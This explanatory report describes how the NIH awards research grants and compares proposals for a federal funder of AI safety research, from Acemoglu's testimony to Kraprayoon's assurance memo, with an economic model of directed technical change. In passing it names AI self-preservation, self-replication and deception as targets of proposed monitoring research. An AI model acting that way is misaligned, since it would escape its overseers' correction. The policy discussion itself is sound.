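# A grant agency for AI modelled on the National Institutes of Health: using peer-reviewed funding to make AI safer

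## How the NIH awards research money

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the US federal government's main agency for medical research. It runs its own laboratories, but most of its money goes to scientists at universities, hospitals and research institutes. They compete for it by writing proposals, which panels of other scientists score. In 2023 the economist Daron Acemoglu told the US Senate that artificial intelligence (AI) may need a federal funder modelled on the NIH, and a bill in Congress would create a grant programme for safe AI.

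Acemoglu wanted AI that serves workers and citizens. He was concerned with the direction of technology, meaning which kinds of inventions get made rather than how fast. Preventing dangerous AI is a different aim. Software that helps an electrician trace faults in old wiring, for example, would serve Acemoglu's aim without helping to prevent dangerous AI.

AI safety research is meant to make AI systems reliable, controllable and resistant to misuse, or to measure how dangerous they are. For example, an experiment might check whether a chatbot will teach a novice to grow a pathogen. Capabilities research is meant to make AI systems able to do more, for instance through a training method that lets a model finish longer programming jobs. Some projects are both. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers developed it partly to make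 models do what people intend, but it also made chatbots far more useful as products. A funder that wanted only safety research would have to judge what a project is likely to lead to as well as the applicant's stated purpose.

### Institutes and budget

The NIH consists of 27 institutes and centres and a central Office of the Director. Many of the institutes, such as the National Cancer Institute, focus on a disease or a part of the body. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* (2026), 24 of the 27 fund research and the other three provide support services. Congress funds each research institute separately and, apart from a few topics such as Alzheimer's disease, lets it decide how to divide the money among research areas. Each institute therefore has its own priorities, and a scientist who wants a grant needs a project that a particular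 institute wants to fund.

In fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September, the NIH had $47.5 billion, 1% more than the year before. The White House had asked Congress to cut the budget to $27.9 billion. Its request for 2027 is a smaller cut of $5 billion, which Congress has yet to approve, according to BioSpace's *Almost every new drug approved from 2010-24 had NIH backing*. Adjusted for the rising cost of research, the 2026 budget is about 10% below its 2003 peak. These figures exclude the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), an independent agency housed within the NIH, which received another $1.5 billion.

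According to the Congressional Research Service, the NIH spent nearly 82% of its fiscal year 2023 budget on extramural research, which more than 300,000 people carried out at over 2,500 institutions outside the agency. About 11% paid for intramural research by nearly 6,000 NIH physicians and scientists, most of them on the agency's campus in Bethesda, Maryland. About 6% went to administration, construction and upkeep.

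### Grants, contracts, prizes and in-house research

An extramural grant is money a funding agency gives to outside researchers, mostly at universities, usually for work they have proposed. The recipient must report to the agency and follow its rules, but does not have to produce a particular result. If the experiment fails, the scientist does not have to repay the money already spent on it.

With a contract, the government buys something it has decided it needs, such as a batch of vaccine for a trial, and the supplier has to deliver it. A cooperative agreement falls between a grant and a contract. It works like a grant, except that agency staff take a substantial part in the project. For a prize, the agency announces a problem and pays only the winners, at the end. Competitors usually fund their own work, so they bear the cost of failure. NIH (2026) describes a growing use of such competitions.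 For in-house research, the agency employs the scientists and equips their laboratories.

The NIH spends most of its money on grants. In fiscal year 2025, grants accounted for $35.3 billion of its total appropriation of $48.5 billion (ARPA-H included), according to NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026). The rest went to contracts, the agency's own laboratories, administration and other costs.

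### One application, from idea to renewal

The R01 is the standard NIH grant for a single research project and the most common kind of project grant. A cell biologist at a university can apply for one in two ways. If an institute has seen a gap in its field and published a targeted call on a defined topic, she can shape a proposal to fit it. She can also submit her own idea under a standing open call, which NIH calls a parent announcement. *Parent and Other Broad Announcements for Investigator-Initiated Grant Applications* explains that these calls supply only policies, forms and instructions, and describe no areas of scientific interest.

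The NIH now steers applicants towards the open calls. *NIH's Path to a Simpler Funding Opportunity Landscape* (Lorsch, 2026) reports that the number of active calls of all kinds fell from more than 800 at the start of 2025 to fewer than 500 at the end. Institutes can still issue targeted calls where they see a strong need, but they also post their interests as "highlighted topics", which scientists can pursue by applying through an open call.

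New R01 applications are due on 5 February, 5 June and 5 October. Suppose the biologist applies in February. Her proposal goes to the Center for Scientific Review, which has run the first level of review for the whole agency since 2025. Before that, 24 separate offices shared the work (Reed, 2026, *One Year Later*). The Center assigns the proposal to a study section, a panel of outside scientists that scores grant applications. An NIH employee, the scientific review officer, recruits the panel, checks its members for conflicts of interest and decides who reads which applications (National Institute of Mental Health, *Peer Review Process*).

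At least three members of the panel write critiques of the proposal. For most research project grants due on or after 25 January 2025, they follow NIH's *Simplified Peer Review Framework*, which groups five older criteria into three factors. The first is the importance of the research, meaning its significance and novelty. The second is rigour and feasibility, which covers whether the methods will give reproducible findings and whether the team can finish in the time proposed. Reviewers score each of these two factors from 1 (best) to 9. They don't score the third factor, expertise and resources, but say whether the investigators and their institution have what the project needs and explain any gaps. The NIH dropped the score for this factor to keep a scientist's general reputation from influencing the result.

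Each reviewer also gives an overall impact score, again from 1 to 9, for the likelihood that the project will have a "sustained, powerful influence" on its field. Reviewers decide this score separately, without a formula, and a proposal can be weak in places and still do well. However, the score for importance limits the best possible overall score (Jacobson, 2026, *Recent Developments in NIH Peer Review*). If a reviewer gives the biologist a 4 for importance, that reviewer's overall score should be no better than 4, however good her methods are.

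The new framework seems to have led reviewers to give more weight to importance, though methods still count for more. Jacobson presents two regressions, each on more than 10,000 applications, that estimate how closely the overall score follows each separate score. In the last round under the old criteria, the standardised weight was 0.65 for methods, 0.25 for significance and 0.09 for innovation. In the first round under the new framework, it was 0.56 for methods and 0.46 for importance.

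The panel then meets, and normally discusses only the applications with preliminary scores in the better half. After the discussion, every voting member, including those who wrote no critique, enters an overall score. The agency averages these scores and multiplies by ten, so an average of 3 becomes a 30. NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) proposes to stop releasing this number. The biologist and the institute would learn only whether her application was "most competitive" (the top quarter), "competitive" (the next quarter) or "not discussed".

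NIH also has temporary review rules in place. A 43-day government shutdown in autumn 2025 forced the agency to cancel more than 500 review meetings, and application numbers have since reached a record. Under NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026), which runs through the January 2027 round, most panels discuss only 30% to 35% of their applications. Applications in the middle third go forward without discussion and can still be funded, while those in the bottom third do not go forward.

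The biologist normally sees her score within a few days of the meeting. The summary statement, with the critiques and an account of the discussion, typically follows within four to six weeks of the meeting. Her application meanwhile goes to a second level of review, by the advisory council of the institute that might fund it. The council, which includes scientists and members of the public, considers whether the work suits the institute's mission and the needs of public health, and decides whether to concur with the study section.

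With limited exceptions, the law forbids an award unless both levels of review have recommended the application, as an NIH podcast on the councils explains. In an August 2026 webinar, however, NIH officials said that both levels are only advisory and that the institute's director makes the final decision (NIH, 2026).

About half of the institutes used to rely on a payline, a cut-off score that largely determined which applications got money. The NIH has told them to stop under its Unified Funding Strategy, announced in November 2025. Programme officers, the staff scientists who look after an institute's grants in a field, now have more to do. They read the full reviews and often attend the panel meetings. At the National Institute on Drug Abuse, staff may ask an applicant to answer the reviewers' criticisms before deciding which projects to recommend to the director. They consider the institute's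 priorities, the work it already funds, and the applicants' career stages and locations within the country.

At the NIH webinar, Lorsch gave the example of two applications that come out of peer review with similar merit. One is from an established scientist at a major institution who already holds several NIH grants. The other is from a mid-career scientist who would have no other NIH grant and whose institution receives little from the agency. The institute may fund the second. Under a strict payline, a one-point difference in their scores could have decided which one got the money.

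If the director approves, staff collect the remaining paperwork and the NIH makes the award, formally to the university, which manages the money for the biologist. The agency traditionally paid a grant of several years in yearly instalments. According to The Transmitter's *NIH awarded 37 percent fewer neuroscience-related grants in 2025*, it announced in July 2025 that it would pay for multiyear grants in a single sum upfront, and it required half of that year's remaining awards to be paid this way. A five-year grant of $600,000 a year then takes $3 million from the current budget instead of $600,000, so other applicants have to wait.

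When the grant nears its end, the biologist can compete for a renewal, with deadlines a month later than those for new R01s. Under NIH's *2.4 The Peer Review Process*, renewals go through the same two levels of review as new proposals, and the study section also judges what she achieved with the last grant.

### Odds, months and hours

The figures that NIH published in March 2026 cover all research project grants, of which the R01 and its equivalents make up the majority.

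| Research project grants | Fiscal year 2023 | Fiscal year 2024 | Fiscal year 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applications | 51,883 | 55,418 | 62,592 |
| New or renewed awards | 11,052 | 10,265 | 8,161 |
| Success rate | 21.3% | 18.5% | 13.0% |
| Average size | $609,790 | $620,265 | $675,426 |

The success rate fell in 2025 because applications rose by 13% and awards fell by 20%, although spending on these grants rose by 3%. If the number of awards had stayed at its 2024 level, about 16% of applicants would have succeeded. The agency attributes the drop in awards partly to the change in payment, so some of the decline may ease, because grants already paid in full will not draw on later budgets.

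NIH's *Standard Due Dates* schedules a February application for scientific review in June or July and council review in August or October. The project can start in September or December at the earliest, but few start that soon. NIAID, the allergy and infectious diseases institute, puts the usual wait from submission to start at 10 to 12 months, and the upper end at 20, in *Where to Check in an Opportunity for the Earliest Start Date*. That guidance predates the 2025 shutdown, which delayed one round of reviews by about two and a half months and the next by about one. A scientist who is turned down and resubmits waits through another cycle.

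NIH engaged more than 31,000 volunteer reviewers in fiscal year 2025. They receive $200 for each day of a meeting and spend dozens of hours preparing, according to *Peer Review at the National Institutes of Health (NIH)*, by the advocacy group 27 UNIHTED. Patel, Gupta and Banks estimate in *America Already Built the World's Largest Science-Vetting Machine* that a reviewer spends 4 to 8 hours on each application and an applicant spends 116. Their essay argues for opening the reviews to private donors and gives no source for either number, so the estimates are rough. If they are right, scientists spent about 7.3 million hours writing the project-grant applications of 2025, or some 890 hours for every grant awarded. Three reviewers for each application would have added between 0.75 and 1.5 million hours.

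## Proposals to build such a body for AI

### Acemoglu's National Institutes of Computing

In his *Written Testimony* (2023) for a hearing of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs on 8 November 2023, Acemoglu wrote that a new federal agency, perhaps called the "National Institutes of Computing", might be necessary to coordinate research effort, funding and priorities, and that the NIH could be its model. The proposal takes up one sentence of the 18-page document, and he did not say how much money the agency should have, who should run it or how it should choose projects.

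Acemoglu wanted the agency to support "pro-worker" AI, which makes workers more capable, for example in education, health care and the skilled crafts. He paired this with "pro-citizen" AI, which informs people about politics without manipulating them. He warned the senators about inequality, surveillance and the control of information by a few companies and governments. His policy ideas did not include research on keeping AI systems under control, and he wrote that he did not believe machines would match humans in all mental tasks within the next several decades.

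The agency was also a small part of his programme, falling under the first of six policy ideas. The others were equal taxation of labour and software, property rights over personal data, a tax on digital advertising, limits on surveillance, and stronger competition policy.

In the same passage Acemoglu praised DARPA, the defence research agency, for the investments and competitions that helped produce self-driving cars. DARPA relies on programme managers, who choose and steer projects on their own judgement, rather than on study sections. A National Institutes of Computing could use either system.

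When senators questioned him, Acemoglu said that a body like the NIH, with both expertise and research money, should explicitly invest in things that are "falling by the wayside", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. He explained that AI companies give generous support to the leading computer scientists and universities, which pushes academic research towards ever bigger models. That reasoning could also justify public money for AI safety research, if companies neglect it. But Acemoglu had just told the committee that the agency's agenda should be pro-worker and pro-citizen, so he wasn't proposing a safety funder.

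He returned to the subject with two other economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026). Their nine policy recommendations do not include a new funding institute. They still recommend grants, but expect existing agencies such as the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the NIH to award them. They want those agencies to support, among other fields, the design of AI that works well with people, since some pairings of human and machine do better than either alone and others do worse.

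They also keep the expertise by suggesting a "consultative AI division" inside the federal government to advise agencies and regulators that can influence how companies develop AI. They do not propose a grant budget for it. They think the nearly $3 billion a year that the government put into AI research between 2022 and 2024 is enough to make a difference, even though industry hired close to 70% of new American AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21% in 2004.

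The 2026 paper puts more emphasis on government purchasing. Public insurance programmes paid $2.1 trillion of the country's health spending in 2023. If Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, paid for care by nurse practitioners who use AI tools, companies would have a reason to build them. Research grants are tiny compared with that market, which may be one reason the paper leaves out the institute.

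The paper also helps show how hard the institute's job would have been. Acemoglu and colleagues describe pro-worker AI as a way of using technology rather than a separate kind of technology. Of the three aircraft maintenance tools they imagine, one guides an untrained person through each step, so that the airline no longer needs skilled mechanics. Another helps a trained mechanic diagnose faults and draws on the mechanic's experience. The same AI model could probably run both. Reviewers at the National Cancer Institute can check whether a proposal is about cancer, but reviewers at a National Institutes of Computing would have to predict how employers would use the results.

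### The bill for safe AI research grants

On 26 October 2023, less than two weeks before Acemoglu testified, Representatives Kevin Kiley of California and Sylvia Garcia of Texas introduced a bill with a different aim. The bill, H.R. 6088, proposed a grant programme on safe AI. It did not get past committee, and AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, lists it as defunct. Kiley introduced an almost identical text alone on 3 December 2025 as H.R. 6402, *Ensuring Safe and Ethical AI Development Through SAFE AI Research Grants* (2025).

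The bill is about two pages long. It opens with findings that AI is spreading rapidly and brings unknown risks, and that research into its safety is urgently needed. It then sets out a policy under which Congress would encourage research so that AI develops with "security, reliability, and consonance with human values". Security and reliability fit AI safety research as defined above, but consonance with human values is vaguer and could also cover Acemoglu's aims.

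The bill's first operative clause orders the Director of the National Academy of Sciences to establish a grant programme "to encourage the development of safe AI models and safe AI research". The bill does not define "safe AI" or say who may apply. Because the programme covers the development of models as well as research, a company could plausibly apply for money to build its next model, arguing that it would be safer than the last one. Some of that money would then pay for capabilities research.

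Next, the Director must write guiding principles and ethical considerations for the programme, after consulting industry, government, academia and "high-tech stakeholders" and inviting public comment. Companies would therefore help to write the principles behind research on their own products. The bill sets no deadline for this step.

The third clause does have a deadline. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Director must send one House and one Senate committee a detailed proposal for the programme, with an administrative budget and a request for an appropriation based on the number of grants. The proposal must:

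- evaluate how existing AI models work, how far they incorporate "some version of safe AI", and how people assess their benefits and risks to society;
- identify the areas that need more research, and give a timeline;
- explain how the programme would invite applications, evaluate the recipients and determine whether they have "achieved promised outcomes".

The last requirement departs from NIH practice, where a grant does not oblige the scientist to produce a particular result. It would suit a project to build a testing tool better than it would suit an experiment. A team that set out to show that a monitoring method works would miss the promised outcome if it found that the method fails, even though it had learned something important.

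H.R. 6402 comes closer to ordering a plan than to founding an agency, and it authorises no money. Even if Congress had passed it on the day Kiley introduced it, the Academy's proposal would not have been due until 3 December 2026, and any sizeable programme would still have had to wait for an appropriation.

The National Academy of Sciences is an odd choice. It is a private, non-profit society of scientists that Congress chartered in 1863 to advise the government, and it is best known for its advisory reports. Both versions of the bill mistakenly refer to the Academy's Director, but its head is a president elected by its members. Giving the Academy the job could keep the grants at some distance from party politics, but it would also put public money under someone whom no elected official had appointed. The bill doesn't specify how Congress or the White House could correct the Academy if it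 spent the money badly, other than by refusing it more.

The bill's prospects are poor. LegiScan, which tracks legislation, lists its status as referred to the House science committee the day it was introduced, and its one sponsor as an independent. FYI, the science policy news service of the American Institute of Physics, lists no co-sponsors. The bill will lapse, as its predecessor did, unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

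### Other plans to fund safety research

The idea that public research agencies should fund AI safety predates both versions of the bill. In *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage and Bryson (2016) called on existing agencies to dedicate money to the ethical, policy and safety questions that AI raises, including ways to control advanced systems. They also supported a new federal commission to coordinate policy and gather expertise.

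Brundage and Bryson saw a warning in the Human Genome Project, which the NIH helped to lead. The project funded separate research on its ethical, legal and social implications. They wrote that observers widely saw this research as having changed neither policy nor the laboratory science, but they cite no study for that judgement, so it rests on the programme's reputation. They advised building safety and ethics into technical projects where possible. A separate safety institute could have the same problem, particularly if the people who build AI models work elsewhere.

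The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), a federal committee that advises the President, made the most direct link between the NIH and AI safety. Its *Implementation of the NIST AI Safety Institute* (2023) concerned the new institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement and standards agency. It recommended enough money for full-time researchers, computing and support staff, so that the institute could award "worthy and significant grants" as well as do its own research. NAIAC offered the NIH as one possible model, noting that 83% of the NIH budget goes to external grants.

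But NAIAC also named the National Center for Atmospheric Research, a research centre with a budget of about $100 million. An institute modelled on it would spend most of its money in-house. The committee wanted the institute's own staff to lead its most sensitive and important research, and it did not say what share of the money should go to outsiders. Its recommendation therefore only partly supports an NIH-like funder.

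A bill from Representative Brad Sherman of California targets a narrower danger, that AI systems will form their own goals. It would authorise federal research grants and set up a programme at NIST to detect and prevent "self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation, self-replication" and other signs that a system is doing so, according to the Office of Rep. Sherman's *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*. Sherman's office consulted Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the risk of human extinction from AI.

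This proposal is the furthest from Acemoglu's and leaves out a large part of AI safety research. Sherman's office says the bill does not focus on AI as a tool that people use, so a study of whether chatbots help novices grow pathogens would probably fall outside it. Some of the bill's targets are much easier to study than others. Researchers can test whether a model can copy itself to another computer, but they have no agreed test for self-awareness. The office speaks of spending "a few million" dollars, which would fund only a handful of NIH-sized research grants.

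Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, gives the most detailed plan for safety funding. The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank on science policy, published the memo in June 2025. By "assurance", Kraprayoon means work that gives people grounds to trust an AI system. The memo picks three fields that companies are likely to neglect:

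- methods for understanding and testing what advanced models can do, including whether they deceive people or help with weapons and cyberattacks;
- protection of AI hardware and of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft and tampering;
- ways to measure and secure AI agents, systems that act on their own, especially when many of them interact.

In Kraprayoon's plan, the White House science office and the NSF would first make these fields official priorities and publish an annual survey of progress. DARPA and the NSF would then lead a consortium of government, universities and AI companies. The companies would contribute computing credits and access to their models. In return, they would get help from publicly funded researchers, early access to the results and the right to use them commercially.

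The consortium deals with a problem that an ordinary grant agency would face, which is that NIH-style funding can buy a university team equipment and supplies but can't get it access to the inside of a commercial AI model if the company won't share it. Kraprayoon expects companies to take part because customers in regulated industries want secure products. That seems reasonable for protection against theft, but less convincing for research that might give a company reason to delay a profitable model. The memo proposes no way to make an unwilling company cooperate.

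Kraprayoon wants the money to be awarded quickly. Most of the agreements would use "other transaction authority", a legal power that lets some agencies sign deals outside the usual contracting rules. The NSF would make small, quick awards through two existing programmes for exploratory and urgent research. In support, the memo says that more than 10% of projects under an earlier NSF scheme of this kind were linked to transformative results. It gives no comparable figure for ordinary grants, so this doesn't show that quick awards do better.

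A new fellowship would supply some of the people who hand out these awards. One track would support doctoral students and recent PhDs who work on AI security and reliability. The other would hire researchers for fixed terms as programme managers to run the small grants, and those who did well could move on to larger programmes at the NSF or DARPA. The fellowship would cost around $40 million a year, including grants, but a pilot could start at $5 million to $10 million.

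Kraprayoon believes agencies could begin without a new law by moving 5% to 10% of their existing AI research money to assurance and security. That would be roughly $150 million to $300 million a year, based on the federal spending that Acemoglu and his colleagues cite. But a later administration could move the money back just as easily, and Kraprayoon accepts that a programme named in law would be more stable.

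Tech Policy Press' *NIST needs an independent foundation* argues for a foundation to support NIST's work on AI, citing the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health as a precedent. Such a foundation can raise money outside the federal budget, and could help NIST attract skilled staff and arrange partnerships with companies. It would add to a public research budget but could hardly replace one. If AI companies were among its donors, it would also face the problem that Acemoglu described to the Senate.

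### The National Technology Foundation

The largest proposal came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to advise on AI and defence. The commission wanted to keep the United States ahead of its rivals, and its proposal had little to do with safety or workers. In the chapter of its 2021 report called *Accelerating AI Innovation*, it recommended a National Technology Foundation, an independent agency alongside the NSF. The NSF would keep funding basic science, while the new foundation would take ideas through engineering and testing towards the market.

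The commission proposed that the budget rise over five years to $20 billion a year, about two-fifths of the NIH's current budget. The money would cover eight technologies, including AI, biotechnology, quantum computing and semiconductors, but the commission did not say how much would go to AI. The President would appoint the director, the deputy director and a National Technology Board that would set policy.

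The foundation would have chosen projects through risk-tolerant competitions for grants and contracts, a unit of DARPA-style programme managers, and prizes. It would also have maintained shared facilities where researchers could build and test new technology.

In the same chapter, the commission proposed a smaller scheme modelled directly on the NIH Pioneer Award. The NSF would give up to 100 leading AI researchers about $5.5 million each over five years, without prescribing outcomes. A small panel of AI experts would rank candidates by their highest score from any reviewer. One enthusiastic reviewer could therefore secure funding for a candidate whom the others disliked, which is very hard at the NIH because it averages reviewers' scores.

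Whether such a foundation would have made AI safer depends on how it would have divided its money, which the commission left open. The commission's priorities for federal AI research include testing and evaluation, resistance to attack, and risk assessment, all of which count as AI safety research. They also include better cooperation between people and machines, which is close to what Acemoglu wants, as well as more autonomous systems and progress "toward more general AI". A funder with these priorities could do a great deal for safety while doing even more to advance capabilities.

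The idea had a forerunner in a draft plan for a National Science and Technology Foundation, which Chuck Schumer, then the Senate minority leader, described to a conference of the same commission in November 2019. According to Thomas (2019), in *Schumer Floats Proposal for Major New Research-Funding Entity*, it would have spent $100 billion over five years, also $20 billion a year. Congress created neither body, and instead used the CHIPS and Science Act in 2022 to give the NSF a new technology directorate.

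AI researchers themselves had asked instead for national research centres funded for a decade at a time (Gil and Selman, 2019, *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US*). Each centre would support around 100 faculty members, 200 engineers and 500 students, and have its own computing equipment. Gil and Selman argued that academic AI research was becoming more experimental, and needed data and engineers that only companies had. The NIH's standard grant, which pays for one project, would not have met that need. Gil and Selman insisted, though, that the centres should not take money from existing grant programmes.

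### What Congress is considering now

The AI bills that have advanced further in 2026 rely on existing agencies. In June, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The center, which was the AI Safety Institute until the Commerce Secretary renamed it in 2025, would evaluate AI systems and write voluntary guidelines.

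The sum is about 0.2% of the NIH budget, and the centre would need much of it for its own staff and tests. FedScoop reported that under the same draft, NIST and the NSF would set up several grants and prizes, including one to broaden participation in AI research and education. The sponsors later split the draft into 11 bills. In July, the House science committee approved the bills sent to it, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

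Two Senate bills would support research by other means. The Future of AI Innovation Act would also write the centre into law and add prize competitions and public datasets, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. The CREATE AI Act would make the National AI Research Resource permanent. The resource gives researchers computing power, data and access to AI models. FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource* quotes one sponsor, Cory Booker, as saying the act would keep a few large companies from shaping the future of AI research alone. His concern is close to Acemoglu's complaint, but researchers would use the resource for capabilities as well as safety.

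Attention has since moved to regulation. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. One is a draft called the SAFE AI Act, which is separate from Kiley's similarly named bill. Such a regulator could make companies act on safety findings, which a grant agency cannot do by itself. The regulator would need reliable tests to justify blocking a model, and publicly funded researchers could help develop them.

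Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres strongly influenced their vote. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. A new funding agency could meet the same resistance, since it would take over subjects that several committees and agencies now share.

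### The proposals side by side

None of these proposals specifies that panels of outside scientists should score ordinary grant applications, the part of the NIH that section 1 described at greatest length. The two with the most detail on selection rely heavily on programme managers and prizes. The proposals also contain little about grant conditions, the rules recipients must follow to receive or keep the money. Kraprayoon's consortium would give companies something in return for access to their models, but no proposal would require a company that takes public money to act on the research findings.

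| Proposal | Goal | Home | Budget | How it would choose projects | Powers beyond funding | Left undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National Institutes of Computing (2023) | AI that serves workers and citizens | New federal agency | No figure | No method given | Coordination of research priorities | Size, leadership, and whether to follow the NIH or DARPA |
| Pro-worker grants (2026) | AI that makes workers' skills more valuable | Existing agencies, plus a new advisory division | No new sum | Existing grant programmes; DARPA-style prizes | Government purchasing and payment rules | How much money to redirect, and how to recognise a pro-worker project |
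| H.R. 6402 (2025) | Secure and reliable AI that accords with human values | National Academy of Sciences | The Academy would propose one | The Academy would propose a method | None | What "safe AI" means, who may apply, and who oversees the Academy |
| AI Safety Institute with grants (2023) | Sound ways to test AI and measure its effects | NIST | No figure | No method given | Standards and guidance | The split between grants and in-house research |
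| AI Research and Threat Assessment Act | AI that does not form its own goals | NIST programme, plus federal grants | "A few million" dollars | No method given | Development of monitoring methods | How to measure traits such as self-awareness |
| Assurance consortium and fellowship (2025) | Reliable and secure AI that people will adopt | DARPA and the NSF | About $40 million a year for the fellowship | Programme managers, quick grants and prizes | Access to company models by agreement | The consortium's budget, and what to do if companies refuse |
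| National Technology Foundation (2021) | American technological leadership | New independent agency | $20 billion a year for eight technologies | Competitive grants, programme managers and prizes | Shared test facilities; a part in setting international standards | AI's share of the money, and safety's share of that |

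## Whether AI research goes in the wrong direction without public money

All these proposals assume that companies and universities, left to themselves, would do too little of some kind of AI research. If they would do enough, a grant agency would be paying for work that would happen anyway. A decade before he testified to the Senate, Acemoglu helped develop a theory of how a market can neglect a whole line of research, though he applied it to energy.

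### How a lead reinforces itself

Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, modelled an economy that makes its goods from a clean input and a dirty one, roughly renewable energy and fossil fuels. In each period, scientists decide which of the two technologies to improve, and they go where they expect more profit. A scientist who succeeds gets a patent for one period. The expected profit from clean research, divided by the expected profit from dirty research, is:

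Πc / Πd = (ηc / ηd) × (pc / pd)^(1/(1 − α)) × (Lc / Ld) × (Ac / Ad)

The letters c and d stand for clean and dirty. Π is a scientist's expected profit, η is the chance that the research succeeds, p is the price of the input, L is the number of workers who make it, and A is the average productivity of their machines at the end of the previous period. The exponent contains α, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much production depends on machines rather than labour. If the ratio is above 1, scientists work on clean technology.

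High productivity attracts research because inventors build on what exists, and improving a good machine by 10% adds more output than improving a poor one by 10%. Employment also attracts research, since an industry with more workers buys more machines. But prices draw research toward the less advanced technology, because it produces less and a scarce input sells for more.

The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, ε, which measures how readily buyers switch between inputs when prices change. If ε is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, as coal and solar power are for someone who just wants electricity. Productivity and employment then influence scientists' choices more than price does, so scientists work on the technology that is already ahead. Their work extends its lead, which gives later scientists even more reason to choose it.

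An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose α is one third, ε is 4, clean and dirty research are equally likely to succeed, and a technology improves by 10% in any period when all the scientists work on it. The profit ratio is then the square of the productivity ratio, apart from a small adjustment for progress during the period. If clean machines start out half as productive as dirty ones, a scientist who switches to clean research earns about 23 cents for every dollar that dirty research would pay. Nobody switches, so dirty technology improves by 10% each period, and the 23 cents falls to 19 after one period and 5 after eight.

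### When a temporary subsidy is enough

A government can break this cycle by topping up the profits of clean research. Paying part of the research costs, as a grant does, works equally well in the model. In the example, the top-up would initially have to be slightly more than 3.4 times the profit. Clean technology would then improve by 10% a period while dirty technology stood still, so the government could gradually reduce the top-up. After four periods, about 1.05 times the profit would be enough. After eight, clean machines would be 7% more productive than dirty ones, and scientists would continue clean research without the top-up.

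Delay makes the job harder. If the government waited eight periods to start, it would have to offer about 19 times the profit and maintain some subsidy for 16 periods instead of eight.

Moving scientists to clean technology doesn't always prevent an environmental disaster. In the model, a temporary subsidy prevents one only if the environment starts in good enough condition and the elasticity of substitution, ε, is at least 1/(1 − α), which is 1.5 in the example. If the clean and dirty inputs are weaker substitutes than that, pollution can keep rising even after all research has moved to clean technology, because economic growth increases demand for the dirty input.

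Acemoglu and colleagues also found that the best policy combines the research subsidy with a tax on dirty production. The tax reduces pollution now, while the subsidy improves the alternatives for later. A government that used only the tax would typically have to set it higher and would reduce consumption more than necessary. For AI, the closest equivalent to a pollution tax would be a rule making companies pay for the harm their models cause, which a grant agency could not impose.

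There is good evidence that fuel and energy prices affect the direction of innovation. When energy prices were stable, manufacturers made air conditioners cheaper, and after oil prices rose, they made them more efficient. A later review, *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics*, describes ample evidence of this effect. Scientists might respond differently to grants than manufacturers do to prices.

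### Whether AI fits the model

The model fits Acemoglu's own goal of worker-friendly AI fairly well. A hospital that wants faster diagnoses can buy software that replaces some of its staff or software that helps them, and once it has bought one, it has less reason to buy the other. The model implies that if developers have a head start in automation, they will keep extending it, and that temporary support could develop worker-friendly tools to the point where they sell without it.

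The lock-in would probably be weaker in AI than in energy, though, because a head start in one line of research holds back the other less when the two share more knowledge. A better language model could run either kind of hospital software, while a better coal boiler does little to improve solar panels.

An electricity company can close its coal plants once solar power is cheap enough, but an AI company can't replace its model with a product of safety research, such as a test for deception. The test makes the model safer to use, much as a filter makes a coal plant cleaner. The 2012 paper includes a variant closer to this situation, with only one kind of machine, which scientists can make either more productive or less polluting. Subsidies can still prevent a disaster in this variant, but they have to be permanent, and they slow economic growth by drawing scientists away from raising productivity.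 If safety research works like this, its funder would need money every year, as the NIH does, because the market would not eventually take over.

The paper also mentions inventions that would help the whole planet at once, for example by speeding up its recovery from pollution. Private scientists in the model don't do this research, because they can't sell the benefit to anyone in particular. The benefit of a freely published method for recognising pathogens designed with AI would be similarly hard to sell.

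The model is more hopeful when ε is below 1, which means the two inputs are complements and each is of little use without the other. Research then shifts towards the technology that lags behind. Ordinary reliability may fit this case. A bank gains little from an AI agent that handles complex transactions if it sometimes sends money to the wrong account, so the developer earns more by fixing the errors than by adding features. A temporary subsidy would make no difference in the long run, since the market already corrects the imbalance. But the bank is paying to protect itself, and it has much less reason to pay for an AI model that refuses to help a stranger attack someone else.

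Safety and capabilities research also compete for the same resources, even where each makes the other more valuable. A company can use a chip to serve customers, train stronger models or run safety experiments, but only one at a time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Li Gan, 2026) gives an illustrative scenario in which a company at full speed puts half its computing power into capabilities research and 5% into safety research.

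Lowering the cost of all AI research could make AI less safe. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models developers who compete on performance and need computing power for both performance and safety. In this model, the effect of cheaper computing on safety depends on whether safety or performance improves faster as developers use more of it. A subsidy tied to safety work avoids part of this problem, provided the recipient doesn't move its own money from safety to capabilities.

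### What a grant has to cover

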